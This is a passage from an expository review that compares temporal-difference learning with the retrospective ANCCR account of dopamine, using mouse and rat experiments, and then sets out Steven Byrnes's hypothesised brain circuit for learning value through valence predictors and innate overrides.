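*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment that Steinberg's group built around blocking. Rats first learned that cue A signalled food. The group then presented A together with a new cue, X, before the same food. Normally the food would now cause no error, and the rats would learn little about X. The group activated dopamine neurons in the VTA while the rats received the food, to imitate a positive error. When X was later presented alone and without stimulation, the rats responded to it more than expected from blocking.

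A later experiment tested whether dopamine could also signal a negative error. Rats learned that each of two cues predicted one food pellet. The experimenters then presented the cues together and gave two pellets, the total the rats should have expected. This should have produced no error and so no change in behavior. But when the experimenters briefly silenced dopamine neurons as the pellets arrived, the rats responded less to both cues afterwards. Nasser and colleagues conclude that dopamine can drive learning in both directions.

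The stimulation results also bear on an older dispute about whether blocking prevents animals from learning about X. Some psychologists hold that animals do learn about X, but that a strong memory of A stops them from showing it. In monkeys performing a blocking task, dopamine neurons stayed silent at the blocked cue, which fits either view. In the rats, a burst at the time of the food changed how they later responded to X, even with no stimulation during the test. Nasser and colleagues therefore favour the view that dopamine affects learning itself.

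An artificial burst does not show what a natural burst signals, however. Stimulation during the food would still make rats learn about X if dopamine signalled that something important had happened and prompted the brain to learn what came before it. *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang et al., 2022) reports a result that is hard to explain if dopamine is purely a value signal. When the reward came before the cue, animals formed both positive and negative associations between the two. Silencing dopamine neurons at the change from reward to cue abolished both kinds. If silencing only lowered the value of whatever the animal was attending to, it should have strengthened the negative association. Seitz and colleagues suggest that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal and not specifically about value.

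### Looking back from the reward

The main rival to the TD account comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose that an animal waits until something important happens and then searches its memory for what came before, rather than trying to predict what will follow every cue. This should be less work because important events are rarer than cues. The model is called ANCCR (short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" and pronounced "anchor").

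1. Every event leaves a fading memory trace. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues still have traces and updates its estimate of how often each cue precedes reward.
2. It compares this estimate with how often the cue would be in recent memory by chance. A cue that is always present precedes every reward but explains none of them.
3. It converts the backward association into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule.
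4. When the evidence that the cue leads to reward passes a threshold, the animal treats the cue as a cause of reward and learns the delay between them. The cue now counts as an important event, so the animal looks for the causes of the cue as well.

The conversion in the third step is

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

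Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, a reward follows ten of those tones, and no rewards come at any other time. The tone precedes every reward, so the backward association is 1, and the forward prediction is 1 × 10/100 = 0.1. If the rewards then stop, the overall reward rate falls to zero, so the forward prediction does too. The backward association stays at 1 because the animal updates it only when a reward arrives.

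In ANCCR, dopamine signals how worthwhile it is to learn the causes of the current event. Dopamine therefore responds to unexpected rewards and to cues that the animal has come to treat as causes of reward. Jeong and colleagues found in simulations that the model reproduces blocking and the effects of reward size and probability on dopamine responses. They argue that earlier experiments had tested dopamine only in situations where ANCCR and temporal difference learning make the same predictions.

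The theories differ on when learning happens. A TD learner updates a value at every step, including the one where an expected reward fails to arrive. An animal that follows ANCCR updates its backward associations only at important events and does not divide the delay between cue and reward into a series of states.

### Eleven tests in mice

Jeong and colleagues looked for situations where the theories make opposite predictions. They measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor in the core of the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where support for the TD account had been strongest.

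Inexperienced mice first received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the sugar grew in every mouse over repeated drops. Under the TD account, it should have been largest for the first few drops and then shrunk a little as the mice learned to expect sugar in this place. Slow discovery that sugar is good doesn't seem to explain the growth, because the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. Responses were also larger after long waits than after short ones, whereas under the TD account an early reward should be more surprising and so produce a larger response.

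Other mice learned that sugar came 3 seconds after the start of a tone. The dopamine response to the tone had already reached its peak by the time the mice began to lick in anticipation. Jeong and colleagues count this against TD learning, in which the value that drives licking should grow together with the error at the tone. This seems to be weak evidence against TD learning, since a TD learner that acts only when a value passes some threshold would show the same lag, and ANCCR needs a threshold too.

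Lengthening the delay between tone and reward from 3 to 9 seconds gave a clearer result. Temporal difference learning predicts a smaller dopamine response to the tone, because a later reward has a lower discounted value. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but their dopamine response did not fall significantly. Dopamine also did not dip at 3 seconds, when the reward used to arrive. In monkeys, by contrast, Schultz reports that dopamine responses to cues fell steadily as the delay to reward rose from 2 to 16 seconds. Jeong and colleagues explain their own result by noting that 9 seconds is still short compared with the long gaps between trials.

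When the experimenters stopped giving sugar, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but the tone kept triggering dopamine release for much longer. When the experimenters kept giving sugar after the tone and added more at random times, the dopamine response to the tone fell faster than it had with no sugar at all. Both results fit a backward association, which survives when rewards stop and weakens when rewards come without the cue. The comparison is weaker evidence against a TD model that assigns value to the time between trials, because extra sugar would raise that value and shrink the jump in prediction at the tone.

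In another task, a second tone sometimes sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the sugar signaled by the first. A standard TD model treats the second tone as the start of a new trial in which the reward is further off, so it predicts a dip in dopamine. The mice showed a burst of dopamine, though a smaller one than usual. A TD model could avoid predicting the dip if its state recorded both tones and the time since each, but the number of states would grow quickly.

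The last three tests concerned the backward movement of credit. In TD(0), an error should appear first at the reward and then move back towards the cue over many trials. Jeong and colleagues saw no such movement, only a growing response at the cue. When one cue led to a second cue and then to reward, responses to both cues rose together, whereas TD(0) predicts that the response to the later cue would rise first. Finally, they suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. Their TD simulation predicted no learning, yet every mouse learned the task and developed a positive dopamine response to the first cue.

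### How a TD model can answer

The best evidence for TD contradicts the result of one of these tests. Ryunosuke Amo, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine responses do gradually shift earlier during learning, like the errors in a TD algorithm. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy.

A clear shift of the dopamine response through the delay between cue and reward would be strong evidence against ANCCR, which gives no reason to expect one. The absence of a shift is weaker evidence against TD learning, which does not always require one. With a long eligibility trace, the first reward raises the value of every recent state at once, so the error can jump to the cue without appearing at the times in between. A long trace can also explain why two cues gain their responses together. The absence of a shift is therefore evidence against TD(0), or TD learning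 with short traces, but does not rule out other forms of TD learning.

TD theorists can also change the states they assume an animal uses, because the formula takes the state as given and nobody knows how a mouse divides up a session. The mouse might treat the time between trials as one state or several, or it might infer that the experimenter has switched the rules. In *latent cause* models, which develop this last idea, an animal keeps one memory for "the tone brings sugar" and another for "the tone brings nothing", and infers which one applies. Such an animal could stop licking during extinction and still remember the original association. A related model, the "value RNN", is a recurrent neural network that learns its own representation of the task from prediction errors.

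Jeong and colleagues could not rule out that some choice of states would let TD fit their data. They object that this choice is unlimited, which makes TD accounts "currently unfalsifiable" unless a theorist fixes the states in advance. The objection is fair, but ANCCR also has free assumptions. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues simply assumed that animals set the length of their memory traces from the time between rewards.

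### The time between rewards

That assumption led to a more precise test. Animals learn more per trial when trials are far apart, just as students remember more from spaced study than from cramming. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much more animals learn per trial when the trials are spaced out.

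Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received sugar solution. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 trials a day, while another waited 600 seconds and had six. The first group took 94 trials on average to start licking at the tone, and the second took 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Both groups therefore needed about the same total time to learn, even though the second had about a tenth as many trials in that time.

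Mice with 30 seconds between trials took 176 trials to learn, while mice with 300 seconds between trials took 16.7, so spacing trials ten times further apart cut the number needed to about a tenth. This proportion did not hold when trials were an hour apart. It predicted learning in 1.3 trials, but the mice needed 3.6.

The rule follows from ANCCR if the animal uses the same stretch of past experience for both parts of the Bayes calculation. The model updates the overall rates of rewards and cues continuously, but updates the backward association only when a reward arrives. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much for the two estimates to cover the same period. Ordinary TD learning does not tie the learning rate $\alpha$ to the time between rewards.

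Longer gaps change other things too, so Burke and colleagues ran several controls. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as those given 50, which rules out boredom, a full stomach or extra nights of sleep as the explanation. Keeping the six-trial mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their trials did not speed up their learning. Filling the long gaps with other tones also made little difference. Adding two drops of chocolate milk to each gap raised the number of trials needed to learn from about 9 to 12, well short of the 27 or so expected if all rewards counted equally. Learning speed seems to depend on the time between rewards of the same kind.

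Another test used a tone that brought sugar only half the time. Tones still came every 60 seconds, so rewards came every 120 seconds on average. These mice learned after 45 rewarded trials, about half as many as the mice that always received sugar. When the probability of reward was 10%, dopamine responses to the tone emerged after a median of five rewards. Two mice in the 50% group developed normal dopamine responses but never learned to lick.

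The 50% group also allowed a direct comparison of bursts and dips. In a simple TD model, the tone's value produces both the burst at the tone and the dip when the sugar fails to come. If that value has reached 0.25, the errors are +0.25 and −0.25, so the burst and dip should grow together. If credit moves back slowly from the reward, the dip should come first. In six mice, the response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip after about 107. Because a small dip might be harder to detect than a small burst, Burke and colleagues also compared each response with its own final size. The tone response had reached 95% of its maximum before the dip reached half of its own.

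Burke and colleagues fitted several models to the licking data and compared them with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises bad fit and extra parameters, so a lower score is better. ANCCR scored 347.2, and a TD model that gave value to the time between trials scored 445.5. A version of the TD model whose learning rate grew with the time between rewards scored 352.7, fairly close to ANCCR. However, this version still needed more total time to learn when trials were further apart, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. Burke and colleagues call the change ad hoc, because a TD learner updates at every moment and there is no particular reason for it to track the time since the last reward. They also acknowledge that a TD model could explain the late dip if it learned the timing of the reward after learning the association, but that model would no longer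 predict the gradual backward shift that other researchers regard as the signature of TD learning.

### Ramps

Dopamine sometimes rises smoothly as an animal approaches a reward, which is a puzzle for the TD account. If the animal knows the route and the reward at the end, each step should match its expectations, and the error should stay at zero.

TD theorists have offered several explanations for dopamine ramps. An animal that is unsure of its position may keep correcting its estimate as it sees the goal get closer. It may also forget part of what it has learned, so that each step again produces a small positive error. Other researchers think the ramps represent value itself and motivate the animal.

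Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, tested ANCCR's prediction that dopamine should ramp up towards the end of a long cue when events are frequent. Memory traces should then be short, so the early part of the cue will have faded from memory when the reward arrives, and the animal links the reward mainly to the last part. Mice heard an 8-second tone and received sugar one second after it ended. The tone either kept a fixed pitch or changed steadily, and the gap between trials averaged 8 or 55 seconds. Ramps appeared only with the changing tone and the short gap. They appeared or disappeared on the first day of each new condition, and within the short-gap sessions a longer wait before a trial weakened the next ramp. Mice running down a virtual corridor also showed ramps only when the gaps were short, although the change there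 took days.

TD theorists need to explain these results, but the results don't clearly refute TD. A TD model could reproduce them if the length of the gap affected the animal's uncertainty or forgetting in a suitable way. ANCCR has the advantage that Jeong's group simulated ramps with short memory traces before running the experiment. However, it has trouble explaining earlier reports that ramps fade as animals repeat the same journey. Floeder and colleagues suggest that the traces lengthen as the task becomes familiar, or that the animals stop attending to their progress.

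### Extra rewards and erased memories

A cue is informative only if reward is more likely with it than without it. Experimenters can therefore weaken an association by giving extra rewards when the cue is absent, a procedure called *contingency degradation*. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) paired each of two cues with a different food, then also gave one of the foods between trials. Rats approached less after the cue for that food. A TD model with a single value for the time between trials would predict a weaker response to both cues, so the model needs separate predictions for different foods.

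Qian and colleagues designed a version of this experiment to decide between the theories. They compared extra rewards that came without warning with extra rewards that followed a second cue. If 50 rewards follow cue A and 50 come at other times, A precedes half of all rewards in either case, so under ANCCR in its simple form the response to A should weaken equally. Under a theory based on prediction errors, the two cases can differ. When extra rewards come without warning, the animal learns to expect reward from its surroundings, which leaves less for A to predict. When a second cue comes first, the animal would link most of the extra reward to that cue instead. They found that unannounced rewards weakened the response to A more, and concluded that animals learn forwards.

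Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. They argue that animals treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. If every reward still follows some cue, the shared association protects A, but unannounced rewards weaken the shared association too. As evidence, they cite how quickly Qian's animals learned about the second cue. The explanation is plausible, but it was not part of ANCCR before, and they concede that neither kind of model naturally includes such generalisation. TD theorists could reasonably ask for the same freedom when they adjust the states in their models.

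The paper's own experiments give stronger evidence. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar half the time. For one group, the experimenters then played only A, without sugar, until the mice stopped responding. For another, they mixed unrewarded A trials with B trials that still brought sugar half the time. Next, neither tone brought sugar for any of the mice. Finally, both tones again brought sugar half the time.

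Mice from the first group licked at A again within a few trials. Those that had received sugar after B relearned A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% of them never relearned it. ANCCR predicts this, because each reward after B comes without A and so weakens the backward association between A and sugar. When the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons for 5 seconds at each of those rewards, the mice kept the memory and relearned A quickly.

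Latent cause models can explain some of this. Rewarded B trials resemble the original training, so a mouse that hears both tones may infer that it is still in the original situation and overwrite what it knew about A. A 2007 model of this kind reproduced the difference between the groups but not the effect of silencing dopamine, though Jeong and colleagues accept that the details of the model might explain this failure. They therefore tested another group, which had five days of unrewarded A trials before any sessions with B. A latent cause account implies that these mice had already attributed the unrewarded trials to a new situation, so later rewards should not have changed the old memory. But the mice were still slow to relearn A. For now this is the hardest result for TD accounts to explain, and other laboratories have good reason to try to repeat it.

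Jeong and colleagues also cite a finding by Burwell and colleagues that removing the dopamine dip at a missing reward makes extinction faster. If the dip were a negative error that lowers the value of the cue, removing it should slow extinction. Jeong and colleagues propose that dips stop the animal from forming a second association, between the cue and frustration. ANCCR then needs a separate explanation for why silencing dopamine at an expected reward makes rats respond less to the cues before it. They suggest that the animal lowers its estimate of the reward's size.

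### One signal or many

On the classic view, dopamine neurons broadcast one uniform signal across the striatum. Individual neurons vary too much for that to be quite right.

Some of this variety may be useful for prediction. In distributional TD learning, parallel channels with different learning rates settle on optimistic or pessimistic predictions. Botvinick and colleagues describe how Will Dabney's group looked for such channels in recordings from VTA neurons during a task with unpredictable amounts of juice. For each neuron, one amount neither raised nor lowered its firing, and this amount differed between neurons. It tended to be larger for neurons that reacted more strongly to gains than to losses, consistent with more optimistic predictions. By combining the responses, the group could reconstruct the approximate range of amounts on offer, which would not have been possible from a single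 average error.

Some dopamine neurons respond to an animal's position, speed or choices as well as to reward, which distributional coding does not explain. Lee and colleagues (2024) propose that each neuron carries the error for one feature of the situation. If an animal's value estimate is a weighted sum of features, as in linear function approximation, the change in that estimate is also a sum, with one part per feature. A neuron whose feature is position would respond as the animal moves, even if the parts from all the neurons add up to an ordinary TD error. This keeps the TD account but makes it harder to test, because a recording from a few neurons might look nothing like the total. Byrnes's account also relies on different dopamine signals, some of which train predictions of things other than reward.

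Unpleasant events are a harder case. Schultz reports that only 5 to 15% of dopamine neurons respond to an air puff or similar event with a burst, and that many others are inhibited. Cues for such events seem to excite 35 to 65% of the neurons when the experimenter mixes them with cues for reward. But when one study made the reward cue a sound and left the unpleasant cue visual, the share excited by the unpleasant cue fell from 65% to below 15%. Schultz concludes that most of these bursts are an early reaction, before the neuron has information about what the cue is. A second response follows within a fraction of a second and reflects the cue's value.

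*Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction* (Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues, 2022) measured dopamine in the accumbens core of rats that heard loud white noise. Dopamine fell throughout the noise, and after about five pairings it also began to fall at the warning cue. This pattern resembles a negative prediction error, but the fall during the noise persisted as the noise became predictable. It was also the same at 70 and 96 decibels, although the rats clearly preferred the quieter noise. Dopamine did recover more slowly after noise that came without warning. Goedhoop and colleagues conclude that dopamine here tracks the presence and prediction of the unpleasant event, but not how much worse it is than expected.

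Dopamine's response to unpleasant events also varies by region. Goedhoop and colleagues note that these events consistently increase dopamine at the tail of the striatum, while in the accumbens some studies have found increases and others decreases. Even a firm result about the accumbens core would not show what dopamine does elsewhere.

### Where the dispute now stands

Researchers on both sides accept that unexpected rewards cause dopamine bursts, that cues come to cause them after training, and that changing dopamine at the right moment changes what an animal learns. ANCCR also still uses prediction errors, but they are errors about the rates of events. The two sides disagree about which quantity the accumbens signal represents, and about whether animals learn by predicting what comes next and correcting those predictions or by looking back from important events to what preceded them.

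Balsam, Simpson and colleagues offer a third account in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024). They argue that learning depends on how much information a cue gives about when reward will come, and that dopamine responses to cues reflect this. Their approach also explains why spacing trials apart helps learning, but Burke and colleagues say that standard versions wrongly predict that animals need just as many rewarded trials to learn when reward is uncertain. Others think that dopamine mainly controls how fast an animal learns. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (2022) reports that dopamine responses to a new cue, before any reward has followed it, affect how well the animal later learns about that cue. A TD error has no obvious role there, because the cue has no value and no reward arrives.

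Almost all the experiments designed to favour ANCCR over TD come from Namboodiri's laboratory or its collaborators, and most of them used mice, simple cues and sugar. The simplest TD model, with one value per cue and a fixed learning rate, cannot explain their results. More flexible TD models might, particularly if the effect of the time between rewards follows from the model instead of being added by hand.

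The answer would affect how to build an AI that learns value as the brain does. A TD learner lowers the value of a cue whenever the expected reward fails to come. A learner of the kind Jeong and colleagues describe would stop acting on the cue but keep the old association, so it could use it again when rewards return. It would lose the association after receiving the same reward enough times without the cue.

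## How does Steven Byrnes's design update its value function from reward?

Byrnes thinks the brain learns value by a form of TD learning that treats reward differently from the textbook version. He describes it as a circuit that is part learned and part innate. This account is one researcher's hypothesis, which he last revised in June 2026. He begins with how an animal can start making digestive enzymes before a meal, which is a simpler problem than reward.

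### A predictor that supplies its own target

Food digests faster if the enzymes are ready when it arrives. Innate circuitry in the brainstem can detect food in the mouth and trigger the release of enzymes, but by then the meal has begun. Byrnes therefore adds a learned component, the *short-term predictor*. It receives signals from all over the brain about what the animal is seeing, smelling, doing and thinking, which he calls the *context*. It also receives a *supervisor* signal, which here is the brainstem's command to release enzymes. The predictor adjusts its connections until its output at each moment matches what the supervisor signal will be a fraction of a second later (0.3 seconds in Byrnes's example). If the smell of food regularly comes just before the command, the predictor learns to send the command when the animal smells food.

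A 0.3-second warning is too short to be much use for digestion. Byrnes extends it by adding a switch with two settings. In *override mode*, innate circuitry sets the enzyme level regardless of the predictor's output. In *defer-to-predictor mode*, the predictor's output sets the enzyme level and also returns to the predictor as its supervisor signal. The circuit is in defer-to-predictor mode most of the time, but innate circuitry overrides the predictor when the animal is eating with too few enzymes, or when enzyme production has continued for a long time without food arriving.

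Byrnes presents this as a diagram, from which we can reconstruct an equation. Let $P(c_t)$ be the predictor's output in context $c_t$, with time counted in steps of 0.3 seconds, and let $R$ be the value that innate circuitry supplies in an override. Then

$$\text{target}_t = \begin{cases} R_{t+1} & \text{if there is an override at step } t+1 \\ P(c_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$P(c_t) \leftarrow P(c_t) + \alpha\,[\,\text{target}_t - P(c_t)\,]$$

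Without an override, the error is the new prediction minus the old one, which is the TD error when there is no reward and no discounting. With an override, the error is the gap between the prediction and a value supplied from outside, as in supervised learning, so Byrnes calls the circuit a hybrid of TD learning and supervised learning. On the three-state chain with a single reward of 1 at the end, the circuit produces the same values as TD(0) after every episode.

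This loop turns the short-term predictor into a *long-term predictor*. Experience stops changing the predictor's output only when the output stays constant between overrides and matches each override when it comes. The output therefore settles on the value of the next override, however far off, or on the average value if the override's value is random. A reader asked Byrnes why the predictor shouldn't give arbitrary outputs until just before the override, since in defer-to-predictor mode its own output counts as correct. He answered that any change in the output is itself an error. Suppose the output is 0 for a minute and jumps to 1 shortly before a meal. The 1 becomes the target for the moment before the jump, so over repeated meals the jump moves earlier until there is nothing left to correct.

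Byrnes illustrates the override that ends a fruitless response with a story from David Burns's self-help book *Feeling Great*. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly vanished, and from then on he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes suggests that the predictors kept producing fear and accepting it as correct because nothing in the context had changed. Eventually, on this reading, the brainstem forced Burns's heart rate and stress hormones back to normal, and that override retrained the predictors. The story fits the circuit, but it is a single anecdote, and Byrnes admitted in an earlier version of his account that his reading felt like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

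### Going upstairs for a sweater

Byrnes uses *valence* to mean a single number for whether the current thought is good or bad, all things considered. For example, someone deciding between television and the gym has to weigh energy, the risk of injury and much else on this one scale. Positive valence keeps the thought in mind and lets it control action, while negative valence makes the person think of something else. A long-term predictor for valence produces the *valence guess*, which serves as the value function, or critic.

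Suppose a person is downstairs, feels cold, and thinks of putting on a sweater from a drawer upstairs. Getting there takes 30 seconds, during which the brainstem gets no evidence that anything good is happening. It therefore stays in defer-to-predictor mode, and the valence guess becomes the actual valence. A guess of +0.6 keeps the person motivated to climb the stairs, while a negative guess would make them drop the idea and turn back.

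When the sweater is on, the warmth and the feel of the wool trigger an override of, say, +1. The error is 0.4, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the guess rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The climb lasts 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds, so TD(0) would need about 100 trips before the reward affected the guess at the bottom of the stairs. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this because the idea of fetching the sweater is part of the context throughout the climb, so one correction changes the guess at every stage.

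When an expected reward doesn't arrive, a textbook TD learner counts it as zero and immediately computes a negative error. In Byrnes's circuit, the target isn't set to zero when there is no override, so the guess stays the same until the context changes or innate circuitry intervenes. If the person opens the drawer and finds it empty, the thought "the sweater isn't here" might have a valence guess of −0.2. This becomes the target for the thought before it, and the error is −0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The circuit can also produce the pause in dopamine firing when a monkey's juice doesn't arrive on time, but only if the context includes some sense of how long the monkey has been waiting.

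With enough repetition, valence also moves from a goal to the actions that lead to it. Someone who has often walked to a shelf for candy may walk there without thinking of candy, because the thought of walking to the shelf now has positive valence of its own. Byrnes uses this to explain why heavily trained rats sometimes keep working for a food they no longer want.

### From many scores to one valence

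Byrnes thinks the brain predicts many other quantities in the same way as valence. He proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of predictors, called Thought Assessors, each trained on a different signal from the Steering Subsystem. For example, different Thought Assessors predict goosebumps, salivation, the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and freezing in fear. He calls their combined output a *scorecard*. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which summarises his proposal, describes the scorecard as a predictor of reward, but this is too narrow because most of its entries predict bodily reactions.

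In Byrnes's design, the genome fixes the entries on the scorecard, such as goosebumps and cortisol, and experience determines how each thought scores on them. There is no innate entry for debt, but a person who has learned what debt is can have thoughts about it that score high on cortisol. The Steering Subsystem can apply its innate rules to these scores, even though innate circuitry cannot recognise learned concepts like debt.

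The same arrangement explains how imagination can affect the body. Suppose a person has learned that thoughts of kittens shivering in cold rain tend to precede tears. The neurons that represent the kittens are part of the world-model, and the predictor for crying uses their activity as context. The person can then bring on tears by imagining the kittens, even though people can't make themselves cry directly, the way they can move a thumb.

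The Steering Subsystem uses the scorecard and information from its own senses, such as pain, hunger and taste, to set the actual valence, release hormones, trigger innate movements, and send each Thought Assessor its training signal. It uses the valence guess as the actual valence unless the other scores or the senses require a different value, in which case it overrides the guess. Byrnes explains how it combines these inputs through examples, without a general formula. For example, if a thought scores high on "about to taste salt" and the body lacks salt, an innate rule can make the valence positive even if the valence guess is negative. Each signal has its own switch, so the brain can use its guess about valence while overriding its guess about goosebumps. Byrnes thinks real circuits probably mix the guess and the innate answer in varying proportions instead of switching cleanly between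 them.

Byrnes traces all desires to innate drives, so he rejects the idea that the Steering Subsystem supplies crude urges while the Learning Subsystem holds a person's considered goals. If someone on hunger strike wants both food and freedom, he thinks the desire for freedom has an advantage because planning and self-control involve thinking about oneself. In his view, such thoughts bring to mind how one looks to other people, which activates social drives such as pride. This explanation depends on innate social drives that nobody has yet worked out in detail.

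### How valence selects thoughts

The actor in Byrnes's design is the *Thought Generator*, roughly the cortex. It also contains the world-model, so it both predicts what will happen and proposes what to do. A *thought* in his sense can be a perception, a memory, a plan, or an action together with its expected result. The senses and the world-model limit which thoughts are possible. For example, someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely believe they are scuba diving off Madagascar, but they can plan a trip there or hum a tune.

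Valence affects these thoughts immediately. A thought with very negative valence disappears and a new one replaces it, while a thought with positive valence gets stronger and can move the muscles. Valence also trains the Thought Generator to produce better thoughts in future. In textbook actor-critic learning, the value signal usually only trains the actor.

Byrnes argues that the brain often compares options one after the other. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and tends to keep the plan with the higher valence. In his view the two thoughts can't be fully active together, because each uses a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and the patterns would interfere. In his example, a fish swimming left to its cave reaches a fork in the kelp and briefly thinks of turning right to the reef. If that thought has lower valence, the old plan returns and the fish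 continues to its cave. Recordings from rats at a fork in a maze support this kind of sequence, since cells in the hippocampus represented one route and then the other.

This arrangement gives the valence guess a great deal of influence. In defer-to-predictor mode, all the information that determines which thoughts are kept comes from learned predictors, and Byrnes more or less agreed with this when a reader raised it. If the guess for a bad plan is too high, the person will follow the plan until an override arrives or a new thought reveals the mistake.

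### The next reward or the sum of rewards

The value function in a textbook predicts the sum of all future rewards, usually with a discount. Byrnes's valence guess predicts only the next override. He calls the two versions *summation* and *switch*. To get summation, we would replace the switch with an adder, so that every target is the reward plus the next prediction:

$$\text{target}_t = R_{t+1} + P(c_{t+1})$$

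Suppose a path leads to an override of +2, then one of +3, and then ends. Before the first override, the value is 2 under switch and 2 + 3 = 5 under summation. After the first override, the value is 3 under both rules, because only the second remains. If another path offered a single override of +2.5, a learner that relied on these values would choose that path under switch and the first path under summation.

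Summation and switch give the same result in some tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, received one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the sum of future rewards was the same as the next reward. The rules differ only in how we describe the other moves. Under summation, each has a reward of 0, which adds nothing to the total, while under switch each has no reward at all, because an override of 0 would replace the prediction with 0.

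Byrnes prefers switch as a model of the brain because of how people remember pain. He doesn't regard stubbing a toe as twice as bad if it hurts for 40 seconds instead of 20, and five minutes later he could not say which it had been. In a similar effect, which psychologists call the peak-end rule, people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. If the pain gives an override of −5 at every step, the value of stubbing a toe under switch is −5 however long the pain lasts, whereas under summation without discounting, 40 seconds of pain is twice as bad as 20.

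This argument is suggestive but weak. Byrnes notes that each rule can imitate the other if the reward depends on the current prediction. For example, to make summation act like switch, we can define the reward during an override as $R_{t+1} - P(c_{t+1})$, so that adding the next prediction gives a target of $R_{t+1}$. People's memory of a pain may also differ from the value that guides their choices.

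The dopamine recordings from Schultz's multistep task are evidence against a pure switch, because they matched a sum over several future rewards better than a prediction of the next one. Byrnes acknowledges that the brain may use something between the two rules, and a mixture might fit both the recordings and the stubbed toe. He has no strong view that the brain must use one or the other, and doesn't think the choice matters much to his larger account.

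Switch would be a poor rule for an animal that relied only on stored values. Suppose that eating a jelly bean now means that a monster will bite your arm off tomorrow. The next override is the pleasant taste, so the valence guess for eating the jelly bean is positive. Byrnes replies that people turn down the jelly bean because they think about tomorrow, and the thought of eating it *and then losing an arm* has very negative valence. The world-model then supplies the foresight that a textbook learner gets from its value function. This works only if the person thinks of the consequence. For example, someone might book a dentist's appointment while thinking of healthy teeth, then cancel it while thinking only of the drill.

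### Rewards that depend on beliefs

In Byrnes's account, reward depends on what the agent is thinking as well as on its action and the state of the environment. A person may enjoy golf when they think about it one way and dislike it when they think about it another way, though the game is the same. Textbooks usually assume that reward depends only on the state and the action. In a video game, for example, a program's reward may be the change in its score, regardless of what the program believes.

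In defer-to-predictor mode, the actual valence is just the valence guess, so it acts more like a value than a reward. For example, it is positive while someone is on the stairs because of a sweater they don't have yet. The nearest thing to a ground-truth reward is an override, which fixed innate circuitry computes. But the inputs to that circuitry include the scores of other Thought Assessors, which are learned predictions. For example, Byrnes thinks laughter occurs when innate circuitry detects a certain mixture of arousal and calm. Someone lying alone in bed can produce that mixture by remembering something funny. The laughter then causes a positive override, though nothing outside the person has changed.

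A false belief could therefore produce a bad prediction and, if it changed the scores that reach the Steering Subsystem, also change the override that is supposed to correct that prediction. For this reason, Byrnes now uses the label "actual valence" in his diagrams for what he used to call "ground-truth value, a.k.a. reward".

Thoughts also follow each other for reasons unrelated to how good they are. Suppose a student doing math homework wonders whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation, and 0.2 seconds later a phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. If the valence is +0.3 for the square root and −0.5 for the appointment, ordinary TD learning gives an error of −0.8 and makes the square root seem like a worse idea, even though the alarm is no evidence about the equation.

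In June 2026, Byrnes added a mechanism that sets the learning rate to zero at such moments, and he calls the result "TD learning with sporadic power outages". Valence can then jump to a new level without changing the value of the previous thought, so the student can leave a half-finished plan and return to it with the same motivation. He thinks the brain does this when certain cells in the striatum briefly stop firing, which a sudden shift of attention can trigger. But some interruptions carry information. If a student touches a wire and the lights go out, her action caused the surprise, and a circuit that stopped learning whenever attention jumped would miss the connection. The mechanism would have to distinguish such interruptions from irrelevant ones, or the student would have to work out the connection afterwards.

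### Rats that wanted salt

Byrnes's main example of a Steering Subsystem that overrides the valence guess is an experiment by Robinson and Berridge (2013), *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, on rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of the cage wall with a sound, and 8 seconds later it withdrew and a device sprayed water as salty as the Dead Sea into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to dislike the lever, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that produce a severe need for salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, though intense saltiness had always tasted disgusting to them.

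A TD learner with one stored value for the lever cannot do this, because every experience had lowered that value and the rats had no new experience that could raise it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes argues that the rats had also learned a separate prediction, that the lever meant salt. The injection didn't change this prediction, but it changed how the Steering Subsystem responded to it. An innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it overrode the negative valence guess. It makes sense for this rule to be innate, because an animal that had to learn it by trial and error might die first.

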